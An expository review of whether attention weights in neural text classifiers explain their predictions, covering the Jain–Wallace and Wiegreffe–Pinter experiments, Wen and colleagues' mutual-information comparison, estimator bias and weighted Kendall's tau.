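The first figure in each row excludes pairs in which one measure is built on the other. The BiLSTM result supports Jain and Wallace, since attention is the outlier. For DistilBERT, the other measures show no consensus, so attention cannot be an outlier. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, had a mean τ between 0.04 and 0.18, depending on the dataset. Agreement also varied with the task. With the BiLSTM, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT reached 0.87 on single sentences from film reviews but only 0.25 on SNLI,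 a dataset of sentence pairs.

Later studies have not restored the consensus. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found that attention and DeepLIFT agreed more closely than any other pair of measures on a news summarisation dataset, with a rank correlation of 0.64. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested importance measures for bias towards particular tokens or positions by applying them to classifiers of artificial sequences of full stops and commas. It argues that such bias causes some of the disagreement.

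Jukić and colleagues hold that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a given decision, so when measures disagree, at least one is unfaithful. Neely and colleagues reply, in effect, that a ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour and that several rankings may be equally faithful. They advise against using agreement as a test. Sarpong and Commey (2026) strengthen the second view in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Every measure depends on choices such as what it means for a word to be absent and what the input is compared with, and they argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two measures is correct before fixing those choices.

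The film-review example supports Sarpong and Commey, since removal and sensitivity to small changes ranked its three hidden states differently and neither ranking was wrong. The agreement test is still useful when a claim about attention specifies a measure, such as the claim that attention shows which words would change the output if deleted. Jain and Wallace showed that attention is mostly a poor guide to this in BiLSTM classifiers. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derives formulas for the gradient and LIME scores of an attention-based model and reaches the same conclusion as Bastings and Filippova, that these scores explain a prediction better than attention weights do.

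### Different weights, same output

To test their second requirement, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights, keeping each text's hidden states fixed. In the permutation test, they shuffled the weights among the positions 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to *waste*, yet the median change was only 0.006. The change was also small for many other texts, including some in which a single word held much of the attention. This may be because the hidden states were so similar that any weighted average of them would be about the same.

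In the second test, Jain and Wallace searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones for each text but moved the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, reached when the two sets of weights have no position in common. The weights they found often came close to this maximum. For the review above, they found weights concentrated on *was* instead of *waste*, and the output was still 0.01. They argued that the two words cannot both be the main reason for the verdict, so it is misleading to highlight either.

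The film-review classifier with *moving*, *overlong* and *film* shows why it is easy to find different weights that give the same output. Its decoder turns the three hidden states into contributions of 2, −4 and 1, and their weighted average determines the output. The learned weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 give an average of 1.22 and an output of 0.77. Weights of 0.22, 0 and 0.78 give the same average and output, but make *film* the darkest word in the heat map. In general, T weights that sum to 1 leave T − 1 free choices, and fixing one output number removes one of them. An IMDB review of average length, with 179 tokens, therefore leaves 177 free choices.

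Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had so much freedom, with a new search for every text, that it was no surprise they found alternative attention weights that preserved the output. Outputs with more parts are harder to preserve, and Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that randomly shuffling the weights considerably changed the output of the question-answering model for CNN articles. The positive class of the Diabetes dataset was another exception. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words there are near-certain signs of the disease, and that the prediction drops when the model stops attending to them.

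### Can the weights be swapped, and must an explanation be unique?

Wiegreffe and Pinter's first argument was that attention weights are not independent of the rest of the model, because the scoring function that produces them was trained together with everything else. The model may never produce the weights that an outside search picks for a single text. Jain and Wallace had conceded that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the model's own attention component. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes a later, blunter version of the argument, which holds that a model with manipulated weights no longer counts as a trained model.

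This argument works well against treating the alternative weights as an equally good explanation of the original prediction, because the model computed its context vector with the original weights. It works less well against Jain and Wallace's narrower conclusion that the output doesn't depend on the model's having attended in that particular way. Intervening on the weights is a reasonable way to test that conclusion, and Serrano and Smith also intervened on the weights. Bibal and colleagues also report a philosophical objection that if attention cannot be isolated from the rest of the network, the weights alone cannot serve as a causal explanation. This objection is a problem for both sides.

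The second argument was that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so the existence of another explanation does not refute it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* still relied on this argument in 2025. But Wiegreffe and Pinter applied it only to explanations that just need to be plausible. For explanations that should reveal how inputs lead to outputs, they called the demand for uniqueness well defined, and agreed that a model able to produce very different weights for the same prediction would not meet that demand. They disputed whether Jain and Wallace had found such a model.

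Whether attention weights give a unique explanation depends on what they are meant to explain. A prediction may have several sufficient reasons, as when a review contains both *delightful* and *charming*. Jain and Wallace thought a model should then highlight all of them, though they accepted that others might be satisfied with a sufficient subset. If the weights are only meant to describe how the model formed its context vector, exactly one set is correct for each text, even if other weights would produce the same output.

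### Tasks that hardly need attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. The simplest replaces the learned weights with equal ones and retrains the model. They measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. Equal weights scored 0.960 on AG News and learned weights 0.964. The scores were 0.934 and 0.942 on 20 Newsgroups, 0.822 and 0.831 on SST, and 0.879 and 0.902 on IMDB. Learned weights helped most on the hospital notes, with 0.899 against 0.938 for Anemia and 0.706 against 0.775 for Diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets from their other tests.

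20 Newsgroups is also where Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations. Without the two news datasets, mean τ between attention and gradients is between 0.37 and 0.47 in the BiLSTM classifiers that Wiegreffe and Pinter kept, so the agreement is still weak. The equal-weights baseline casts more doubt on the BiLSTM figures from *Order in the Court*, because the BiLSTM's accuracy with equal weights was within 0.01 of its accuracy with learned weights on all five of the paper's datasets. DistilBERT did depend on its learned weights. Without them, its accuracy on one dataset of sentence pairs fell from 0.779 to 0.599.

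The test shows only whether a model could learn the task without attention, since the encoder can adapt to equal weights during training. A model trained with attention may still rely on it.

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace studied tasks where attention clearly helps. On hospital notes, adding attention to an LSTM raised the area under the ROC curve (the chance that the model ranks a positive case above a negative one) by about 0.10. They then replaced the learned weights at test time with weights computed from a logistic regression, a linear model that gives each word a fixed score. Unlike the earlier search, this method applies one rule to all texts and cannot tune the weights to each one. The area fell from 0.71 to 0.69 for readmission and from 0.86 to 0.81 for classifying patients' conditions, and it rose from 0.79 to 0.81 for complications of knee surgery.

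Jain and colleagues took this as further evidence that learned weights are hard to interpret. Performance seems to drop more when measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is more sensitive to errors on rare positive cases. That area fell from 0.58 to 0.48 for patients' conditions and from 0.47 to 0.41 for mortality. So the replacements did not fully do what the learned weights did, at least in a model that had trained with the learned ones.

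### Training alternative models as a whole

Whether two sets of attention weights count as very different depends on how much the weights vary anyway. To measure this, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, and compared each model's attention with that of the original. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied widely on texts in the negative class of Diabetes, which made the large divergences that Jain and Wallace had found there less impressive. This variation is also a problem for anyone who reads the weights as reasons, because equally ordinary training runs can highlight different parts of the same text.

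They then trained whole models to be adversaries. Each new model had to imitate the original's outputs while attending elsewhere, for all texts at once and with one set of parameters. With primes marking the new model, training minimised

TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) − λ × KL(a′ ‖ a)

TVD is the total variation distance between the outputs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, and a larger λ rewards more distant attention. These are the best-performing models whose attention differed from the original by more than 0.4 on average, on the scale that ends at 0.69:

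| Dataset | F1, original model | F1, alternative model | Mean output difference | Mean attention divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Trained models with very different attention weights can therefore perform equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter said this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but that the search on individual texts had considerably exaggerated the effect. How far training could change the weights without hurting performance depended on the dataset. On SST, the divergence could rise to about 0.65 with almost no loss in performance. On Diabetes, a divergence of 0.646 lowered F1 to 0.690, below the score with equal weights. In a plain-language summary, *Explaining machine learning models for natural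 language* (2020), they wrote that alternative weights can be found but are not necessarily as common as others had claimed.

The trained alternatives show that the task and the outputs don't determine where a model attends, but they don't show that a particular model's weights misdescribe its computation. Each alternative model has its own encoder and hidden states, and its weights may describe its own computation accurately. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found a similar pattern outside attention. Across 20 datasets, when two models made the same prediction, they differed on at least one of their three most important features in 76.8 per cent of cases, which the paper attributes to real differences between the models. Wen and colleagues later reused the trained alternatives to compare learned and alternative attention in terms of information.

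### Learned weights as guides for a simpler network

For their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights from a trained model and imposed them on a simpler network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help this network too. They report F1 for four kinds of weights:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
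|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an alternative model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network did better with the BiLSTM's original weights than with weights it learned itself. The alternative weights did much worse than the original ones on three datasets, and on SST and IMDB they were worse than no guidance at all. On Anemia they did as well as the original weights, perhaps because the alternative model's attention had changed less there. These results suggest that learned weights are not arbitrary. In their conference talk, Wiegreffe and Pinter made being useful out of context one of three conditions for faithful attention, along with being necessary for good performance and being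 hard to manipulate.

Usefulness to another network is an odd test of faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the weights encode a measure of word importance that doesn't depend on the model, but a faithful explanation has to depend on the model, including its mistakes. If a BiLSTM ignored the most informative words, faithful weights would be of little use to another network. The BiLSTM also computes its weights after reading the whole text, so they may help the simple network by passing on information about context, such as a nearby negation, that it could not have obtained by itself.

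The failure of the alternative weights is just as ambiguous. An alternative model might store its evidence in the hidden state at *the* and attend to that state, so its weights would rank its own hidden states correctly. The simple network, given the same weights, would receive only the word *the* from that position and do badly.

### What neither side measured

By the end of 2019 the two sides agreed on more than the titles of their papers suggest. In BiLSTM classifiers, attention is a poor guide to which words have the largest gradients or would change the output most if deleted. Very different attention weights can also produce the same outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that learned weights still tend to fall on words useful for the task, and that whether attention works as an explanation depends on the dataset. Three years later, Bibal and colleagues found that how to evaluate faithfulness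 was still an open question.

The dispute settled much less about hidden states. Attention's correlations with gradients and leave-one-out concern words, and the algebra above suggests that much of the weak agreement comes from the encoder, before the attention step.

The swapping tests worked directly on hidden states, but like single removals, they are misleading when states carry duplicate evidence. In the review with *delightful*, *charming* and *slow*, moving all of the weight from *charming* to its duplicate *delightful* changes the heat map a lot but leaves the output unchanged, even though the output depends on exactly those two states. Telling such states from irrelevant ones requires measuring how much information each hidden state contains about the output, which neither side did.

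## How can mutual information show what a hidden state says about the output?

Mutual information measures how well a hidden state predicts the output, regardless of what the other states contain. It can therefore distinguish a duplicate state from an irrelevant one, which a removal test cannot do. Wen and colleagues used it to test whether the most-attended hidden states are also the most informative. Their values depend heavily on how they converted continuous vectors into discrete categories.

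### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If a model gives output y with probability p(y), the entropy of its output in bits is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Two equally likely outputs have an entropy of 1 bit, five equally likely outputs have log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, and an output that never varies has 0. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after X is known, and mutual information is the reduction:

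I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits.

Suppose a classifier reads 100 documents, and the most-attended hidden state in each document is one of two kinds, A or B:

| Kind of hidden state | Positive output | Negative output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 40 |

Half of the outputs are positive, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Among the documents with a state of kind A, 80 per cent of outputs are positive, which leaves an uncertainty of −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits. The uncertainty is the same for kind B, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. If all four counts were 25, the odds would be even for either kind and the mutual information would be 0. Someone who knows the kind can guess the output correctly 80 per cent of the time instead of 50, although 0.28 bits may look small.

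Swapping the two columns of the table would leave the result at 0.28 bits. Like an attention weight, mutual information has no sign, so evidence for a decision counts the same as evidence against it. Wen and colleagues measure information about the model's output rather than the correct answer, so a state that caused the model to make a mistake can count as informative.

### One value for each attention rank

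A single document contains one output and one vector at each position, which is not enough to estimate a probability. Wen and colleagues therefore sort each document's hidden states by attention weight and pool the states of equal rank across documents. In the film review where *moving* had a weight of 0.67, *film* 0.24 and *overlong* 0.09, the states for these words go into the pools for ranks 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Each pool contains one state per document, whatever word it came from.

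Within each pool, k-means clustering replaces every vector with the label of its cluster. K-means starts with a fixed number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Wen and colleagues used 50 to 200 clusters, choosing the smallest number that left at least two states in every cluster. Since this condition is usually easiest to meet with few clusters, the rule should often give 50.

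Wen and colleagues also had to turn the output into categories. For tasks with two classes, they clustered the model's output scores into five groups, which keeps some of the difference between confident and uncertain predictions. For natural language inference and question answering, they used the predicted class. They then counted how often each cluster occurred with each output group and applied the formula above to get one mutual information value per rank. They compared these values with the average attention weight at each rank using a weighted version of Kendall's τ, in which disagreements among highly ranked items count for more.

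Wen and colleagues also had to decide how many ranks to keep. Keeping too few leaves most hidden states out of the comparison, while keeping too many excludes short documents, which have no state at the lower ranks. They state their rule in two slightly different forms. In one, they stop at the 10th percentile of document length or at the point where 80 per cent of the selected states have attention weights above 0.00001, whichever comes first. The other form has no length limit and applies the 80 per cent condition to the states at the last rank kept.

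They leave out states with tiny weights on the grounds that training hardly adjusts them, because a tiny weight passes back a tiny gradient. But an encoder uses the same parameters at every position, so what it learns from heavily attended positions also shapes the states at the others, which weakens this argument. Serrano and Smith's removal tests also suggest that states with tiny weights can hold evidence. Without these states, the comparison can show whether attention correctly ranks the remaining ones, but it can miss an informative state with a tiny weight.

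### Why the clusters decide the result

The hidden states of Wen and colleagues' recurrent encoder have 256 components, so two documents will almost never produce exactly the same vector. Without clustering, each vector in a pool would occur once and identify a single document, which has only one output. The estimated H(Y|X) would then be 0, and the estimated information would equal H(Y) at every rank, even for a network with random weights. Putting all the vectors into one cluster would instead give an information of 0. The differences between ranks therefore come from how the clusters divide the vectors.

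Researchers had already met this problem when measuring how much information a network's layers retain about its input. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, point out that a layer's activity is usually a fixed function of the input, with no randomness. If the input is continuous, the mutual information between the two is then generally infinite. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain that if the input is discrete and the activation functions are strictly increasing, as tanh is, the mutual information is constant for almost any weights and equals the entropy of the input. When Saxe and colleagues computed it at full machine precision for 4,096 equally likely inputs, it stayed at log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits for most layers throughout training.

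A bidirectional recurrent encoder computes each hidden state from the whole text. If different texts always produce different states, each state determines the text and therefore the output. The true mutual information then equals the output's entropy at every rank, and collecting more documents would not change this. In practice, the influence of distant words may fade below the computer's rounding precision, which would lower the mutual information somewhat. An encoder that processes each token separately mostly avoids the problem, because every occurrence of *film* produces the same hidden state, which reveals the word but not the rest of the document.

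The way activation values are grouped can change the estimated mutual information substantially. An earlier study had reported that networks first gain information about their input during training and later lose some of it. Saxe and colleagues reproduced the loss in a tanh network when they divided each unit's range into 30 equal intervals. When they spaced the intervals differently, the loss disappeared from most layers of the same network. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen confirmed that different binning methods give qualitatively different results.

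Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the binned values had measured how tightly the states cluster, not mutual information. As a network learns, its states for inputs of the same class move closer together, so they occupy fewer bins and the measured information falls. Wen and colleagues' values have a similar geometric meaning, since they are high when nearby hidden states occur with similar outputs. This is reasonable to measure before a single-layer decoder, which turns nearby context vectors into nearby outputs.

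A measure based on distances between hidden states, however, depends on the scale of their components. Suppose we multiplied the first component of every hidden state by 100 and adjusted the scoring function and decoder to cancel the change. The attention weights, outputs and true mutual information would all stay the same. The clusters would change, because distances between states would depend almost entirely on the first component. Saxe and colleagues give a similar example in which two networks compute the same function but the measured information differs.

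K-means does have an advantage over dividing each component into intervals, because it limits the total number of categories, so documents have to share them. With 256 components, even two intervals each would allow 2²⁵⁶ patterns. Goldfeld and colleagues tried only two intervals per unit in a network that recognises handwritten digits, and nearly all of its 10,000 test images still produced different patterns.

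### How small samples inflate the estimate

Clustering can only lose information, since a cluster label contains nothing that was not in the vector. Estimating the probabilities from a limited number of documents instead inflates the measured information, because even if the clusters and outputs are unrelated, some clusters will coincide with some outputs more often than others by chance.

Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of this bias. With K clusters, L output groups and n documents, the estimate is too high on average by about

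(K − 1)(L − 1) / 2n nats

In the example with 100 documents, this is 1/200 of a nat, or 0.007 bits, which hardly affects the result of 0.28. The smallest test set in Wen and colleagues' study is 20 Newsgroups, with 334 documents. With 50 clusters and 5 output groups, the bias is 49 × 4 / 668 = 0.29 nats, or 0.42 bits. The highest possible value is 2.32 bits, and that only if the five output groups are equally large. A completely uninformative rank would therefore appear to have almost a fifth of the maximum. The larger test sets have much less bias:

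| Dataset | Test documents | Bias with 50 clusters | Bias with 100 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 334 | 0.42 bits | 0.86 bits |
| Anemia | 1,262 | 0.11 bits | 0.23 bits |
| SST | 1,725 | 0.08 bits | 0.17 bits |
| IMDB | 4,356 | 0.03 bits | 0.07 bits |

Wen and colleagues describe no correction for this bias, but they may not need one because they compare ranks with one another. If every rank has the same number of documents, clusters and output groups, the formula gives the same bias for every value. Subtracting it, as Bâ proposes, would then bring the values closer to the truth without changing their order.

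The bias does not cancel when ranks have different numbers of clusters. On 20 Newsgroups, a rank with 100 clusters would score 0.43 bits higher than an equally informative rank with 50. Steck (2012), in *Ranking by Dependence*, warns that this bias makes rankings unfair when variables have different numbers of categories.

The bias can also differ between ranks with the same number of clusters, because it depends on how many combinations of cluster and output occur. *Noise-invariant representations of sound emerge along the canonical cortical hierarchy*, a study of brain recordings, uses a version of the bias formula that counts only those combinations. For 20 Newsgroups with 50 clusters, this version gives a bias of 0.42 bits for an uninformative rank whose clusters occur with all five output groups. For a perfectly informative rank, where each cluster occurs with only one output group,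 the bias is slightly below zero. Small samples therefore raise the estimates for uninformative ranks most and shrink the differences between ranks.

Two ranks whose values differ by only a few hundredths of a bit could easily change places in another sample of documents. Steck gives the standard deviation of the estimate for unrelated variables as √(d/2)/n nats, where d is (K − 1)(L − 1). For 20 Newsgroups with 50 clusters, this is 0.04 bits.

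An alternative to the formula is to shuffle the outputs randomly among the documents, recompute the mutual information, and subtract the average over many shuffles from the original estimate. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* used 100 shuffles and found the correction most important when the true information was low. When the true information is high, this method subtracts too much, because shuffling creates combinations of categories that never occur in the real data. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis* found that this led to a severe underestimate. A shuffled baseline would still be useful for attention weights, since it would show which ranks contain more information than expected by chance.

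These corrections come mostly from neuroscience, where data are often scarce, but researchers have begun applying them to language models. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) typically corrected its counts for this bias and compared the results with a second family of estimators, which limits the worst possible error.

### Would a better estimator help?

Several methods estimate mutual information from continuous vectors without clustering them. Nearest-neighbour methods use the distances between samples. Variational methods train a network to distinguish real pairs of values from randomly matched ones, then derive a lower bound on the mutual information from how accurately it does so. Generative methods train a model of the data's distribution and use it to compute the mutual information.

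*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared all three kinds of estimator on data with known mutual information and found that none was best in every case. Nearest-neighbour methods did best with few dimensions and small samples. Variational methods worked with as few as 500 samples when the mutual information was low, but failed when it was high. Generative methods worked better with high mutual information and many dimensions, but tended to overestimate when there were few samples.

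One test by Foresti and colleagues resembles the problem with hidden states. They paired photographs so that they shared a known amount of information about their class, up to 2.3 nats, and replaced each photograph with the features a trained network had extracted from it. With 16 features, a nearest-neighbour method was accurate to within 0.01 nats. With 512 features, it did not finish within the time limit, but variational methods were still accurate to within 0.05 nats. On raw images of handwritten digits, the variational methods were off by 0.24 to 1.36 nats whenever the images shared any class information. Foresti and colleagues therefore recommend compressing the data first, even for neural estimators.

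More data does not always make estimates of mutual information accurate. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) includes a test with ten-dimensional variables and unlimited data in which every estimator underestimated the true value.

McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that if a method's lower bound on mutual information is almost always valid for any distribution, then with N samples that bound will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats. Such a method can't reliably give a tight bound when the true information is hundreds of bits. The limit isn't a problem here, because it is 16.6 nats for 334 documents, and information about five output groups can't exceed 1.6 nats.

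More seriously, a perfect estimator would bring back the problem that clustering was meant to solve. If the hidden state at every rank determines the whole text, an accurate estimate of the mutual information equals the output's entropy at every rank and so gives no information about attention. Saxe and colleagues likewise stress that choosing bins or adding noise is a separate issue from estimating accurately.

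Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the problem by putting real noise into the network, so that very similar states became hard to tell apart. In the digit network, small amounts of noise barely changed the number of errors, which stayed at about 50. But measuring information this way takes many samples. For a small network whose layers had at most 12 units, they calculated from their theory that they needed 4 billion samples, though they found 4 million enough in practice.

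Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead change what is being measured. They give the example of encrypted messages, which contain complete information about an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Their measure therefore specifies a family V of predictors that the observer may use. The remaining uncertainty H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average value of −log₂ f(y|x) that any predictor f in the family achieves, where f(y|x) is the probability it gives to the actual output. Usable information is the improvement over predicting without X:

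I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family of predictors, it can be much lower, and processing the data can increase it, as decrypting a message does. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can hold much total information about an output but little usable information if it encodes the output in a highly nonlinear way. Suppose a hidden state has two components, each independently 1 or −1 with equal chance, and the output is positive when they are equal and negative otherwise. The state contains one bit of information about the output, but a linear predictor can do no better than guess.

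Usable information suits the attention question well because the decoder in these classifiers is a single layer. One could train a linear predictor on the states at each rank and measure how much it improves on guessing. Xu and colleagues prove that such estimates become reliable with enough data if the family of predictors is simple, and the error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples. A linear predictor would avoid the degenerate result, since it generally can't recover the output from every distinct vector when there are many more documents than components. With only 334 documents and 256 components, it could still overfit badly, so one would have to test it on held-out documents.

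Wen and colleagues' measure also fits this framework, because the information in the cluster labels equals the usable information for predictors that see only a state's cluster. Their values therefore measure what such a predictor could learn from a hidden state, but the model's own decoder uses the vector itself.

### Information in pairs of hidden states

A separate value for each rank doesn't show how the states work together. The standard example is XOR, or "exclusive or", a rule that gives a positive output when exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose two hidden states can each be 0 or 1, and 100 documents are divided equally among the four combinations:

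| First state | Second state | Output | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | negative | 25 |
| 0 | 1 | positive | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | positive | 25 |
| 1 | 1 | negative | 25 |

Whether the first state is 0 or 1, the output is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the first state alone carries no information about it. The same is true of the second state. Together, the two states determine the output and carry one bit of information about it. Ranking states by their individual information would put both at the bottom, even though the output depends only on them.

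Duplicates have the opposite pattern. If two identical states each determine the output, each carries one bit, but the pair still carries only one. The chain rule covers both cases:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁)

The last term is the information that the second state adds once the first is known. It is one bit for XOR and zero for duplicates. Many cases lie between these extremes, such as an output that is positive only when both states are 1:

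| Relation between the states | First alone | Second alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| XOR | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Positive only if both are 1 | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.81 bits |

Duplicates are probably the greater concern for the models in the attention dispute. If a recurrent encoder copies the same evidence into many hidden states and attention puts most of its weight on one of them, the others will have low attention but high mutual information with the output. The comparison then counts them against attention, even though the model doesn't need to attend to them.

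Pure XOR can't determine the decision at the attention step of a two-class model with a single-layer decoder and scores that each depend on one hidden state. If w and b are the decoder's weights and bias, the model predicts the positive class when

Σ exp(e_i) (w · h_i + b) > 0

Each state adds its own term to this sum. For XOR, the sum would have to be positive for 01 and 10 and negative for 00 and 11. But the sums for 01 and 10 together contain the same four terms as the sums for 00 and 11, so the two totals are equal and can't have opposite signs. The encoder would therefore have to combine the two words beforehand, and a single hidden state could then contain the answer. The sum can still represent a rule that requires both states to be 1, so ranking states by their individual information can still undervalue those that matter mainly in combination.

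Measuring pairs of ranks would reveal such combinations, but it needs far more data. Two ranks with 50 clusters each give 2,500 possible pairs of labels. Most of the 334 documents in 20 Newsgroups could then have a unique pair, and the estimate would again approach the output's full entropy. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* confirms in simulations that the upward bias of joint information grows with the number of categories and falls with the number of samples. Using two clusters per rank would reduce the bias for a pair to about 0.03 bits on 20 Newsgroups, but it would discard most of the detail in the hidden states.

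## Are the most-attended hidden states the most informative ones?

In one kind of text classifier, the most-attended hidden states are usually the most informative, on average over many documents. Wen and colleagues combined three encoders with three attention mechanisms and trained each of the nine combinations ten times on each of eleven datasets. They used the clustering method described above to check whether attention ranks with larger average weights also had more mutual information with the output. A BiLSTM with additive attention gave the best match, with an average weighted Kendall's τ of 0.92. Changing the random seed changed τ by 0.02 on average and 0.05 at most.

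The datasets were seven text classification tasks, three sets of bAbI questions and SNLI. Jain and Wallace had also used most of them, so a τ of 0.92 is surprising next to the weak correlations reported in 2019. The measure itself partly explains the difference. A harder problem in interpreting the result is that a large attention weight can make a hidden state informative about the output.

### How weighted τ counts disagreements

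Shieh (1998), in *A weighted Kendall's tau statistic*, introduced a version of τ that can emphasise either end of a ranking. Henzgen and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Weighting by Tying*, give its formula as

τ_w = Σ w_ij (C_ij − D_ij) / Σ w_ij

The sums run over all pairs of items. C_ij is 1 if the two rankings put items i and j in the same order and 0 otherwise, and D_ij is 1 if the orders are opposite. Shieh proposed setting w_ij = v_i v_j, where v_i is the weight of rank i. Wen and colleagues cite Shieh and use the average attention weight at each rank as v_i.

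Suppose there are four ranks with average attention weights of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. The pair of top ranks counts 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, the pair of bottom ranks counts 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and all six pairs together count 0.2825. If mutual information reverses only the top two, τ_w is (0.2825 − 2 × 0.15) / 0.2825 = −0.06. Other disagreements matter much less:

| Ranking by mutual information | Plain τ | Weighted τ |
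|---|---|---|
| Same as attention | 1 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | 0.67 | −0.06 |
| Bottom two swapped | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Top one kept, other three reversed | 0 | 0.70 |

Weighting the top ranks limits the distortion that unimportant items cause in plain τ. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, ranked the roughly four million pages of English Wikipedia by several measures of importance and found that this distortion can go in either direction. Plain τ was only 0.75 between the rankings by number of incoming links and by PageRank, even though both put nearly the same pages at the top. It was 0.92 between the rankings by closeness and by harmonic centrality, whose top 20 pages had no page in common.

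The drawback of weighted τ is that it can depend almost entirely on one item. In the example with four ranks, the three pairs that include the top rank carry 85 per cent of the total weight. A random ranking has a one-in-four chance of putting the right item first, and would then score at least 0.70 however it ordered the rest. Unrelated rankings still score zero on average, because the weights here come from attention alone, so reversing the other ranking only changes the sign of τ_w. Lombardo (2025), in *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients*, warns that the average can differ from zero when the weights depend on both rankings.

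An average of 0.92 over eleven datasets and ten runs is not due to chance. It means that wrongly ordered pairs held about 4 per cent of the total pair weight. Where attention was concentrated, the average mainly shows that the top-ranked hidden state was the most informative one, and shows little about the order further down.

### Retraining parts of the model

Wen and colleagues ran two tests on the BiLSTM with additive attention to find out whether attention had learned to find informative states, or whether the encoder had moved information into the states that already had high attention weights. In one, they kept the trained hidden states and trained a new attention mechanism from scratch. In the other, they fixed the attention weights and trained a new encoder and decoder.

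They also repeated the comparison on models that they had trained to attend differently, using the method of Wiegreffe and Pinter. This worked only for the classification datasets. On bAbI and SNLI, the training failed to produce attention that differed from the original. The table shows how τ changed from its value in the normally trained model:

| Dataset | Attention relearned over fixed states | Attention fixed, the rest retrained | Trained to attend differently |
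|---|---|---|---|
| SST | +0.02 | −0.71 | −0.04 |
| IMDB | +0.01 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| AG News | +0.07 | −0.75 | −0.05 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 0.00 | −0.30 | −0.02 |
| 20 Newsgroups | +0.07 | −1.32 | −0.09 |
| Anemia | +0.01 | −0.97 | −0.02 |
| Diabetes | +0.01 | −1.23 | −0.05 |
| bAbI 1 | +0.02 | −1.70 | |
| bAbI 2 | +0.06 | −1.22 | |
| bAbI 3 | 0.00 | −0.66 | |
| SNLI | +0.05 | −0.07 | |

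Relearned attention matched the information in the states at least as well as the original attention did. With fixed attention, τ fell on every dataset, though barely on SNLI. Wen and colleagues concluded that additive attention modules "learn to assign higher attention scores to the representations with higher MI", and that the BiLSTM does not contribute to the match.

The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow from the test. The fixed states came from an encoder that had been trained together with an attention mechanism, so the encoder may already have concentrated its evidence in a few states. A new attention mechanism would then easily learn to give those states high weight.

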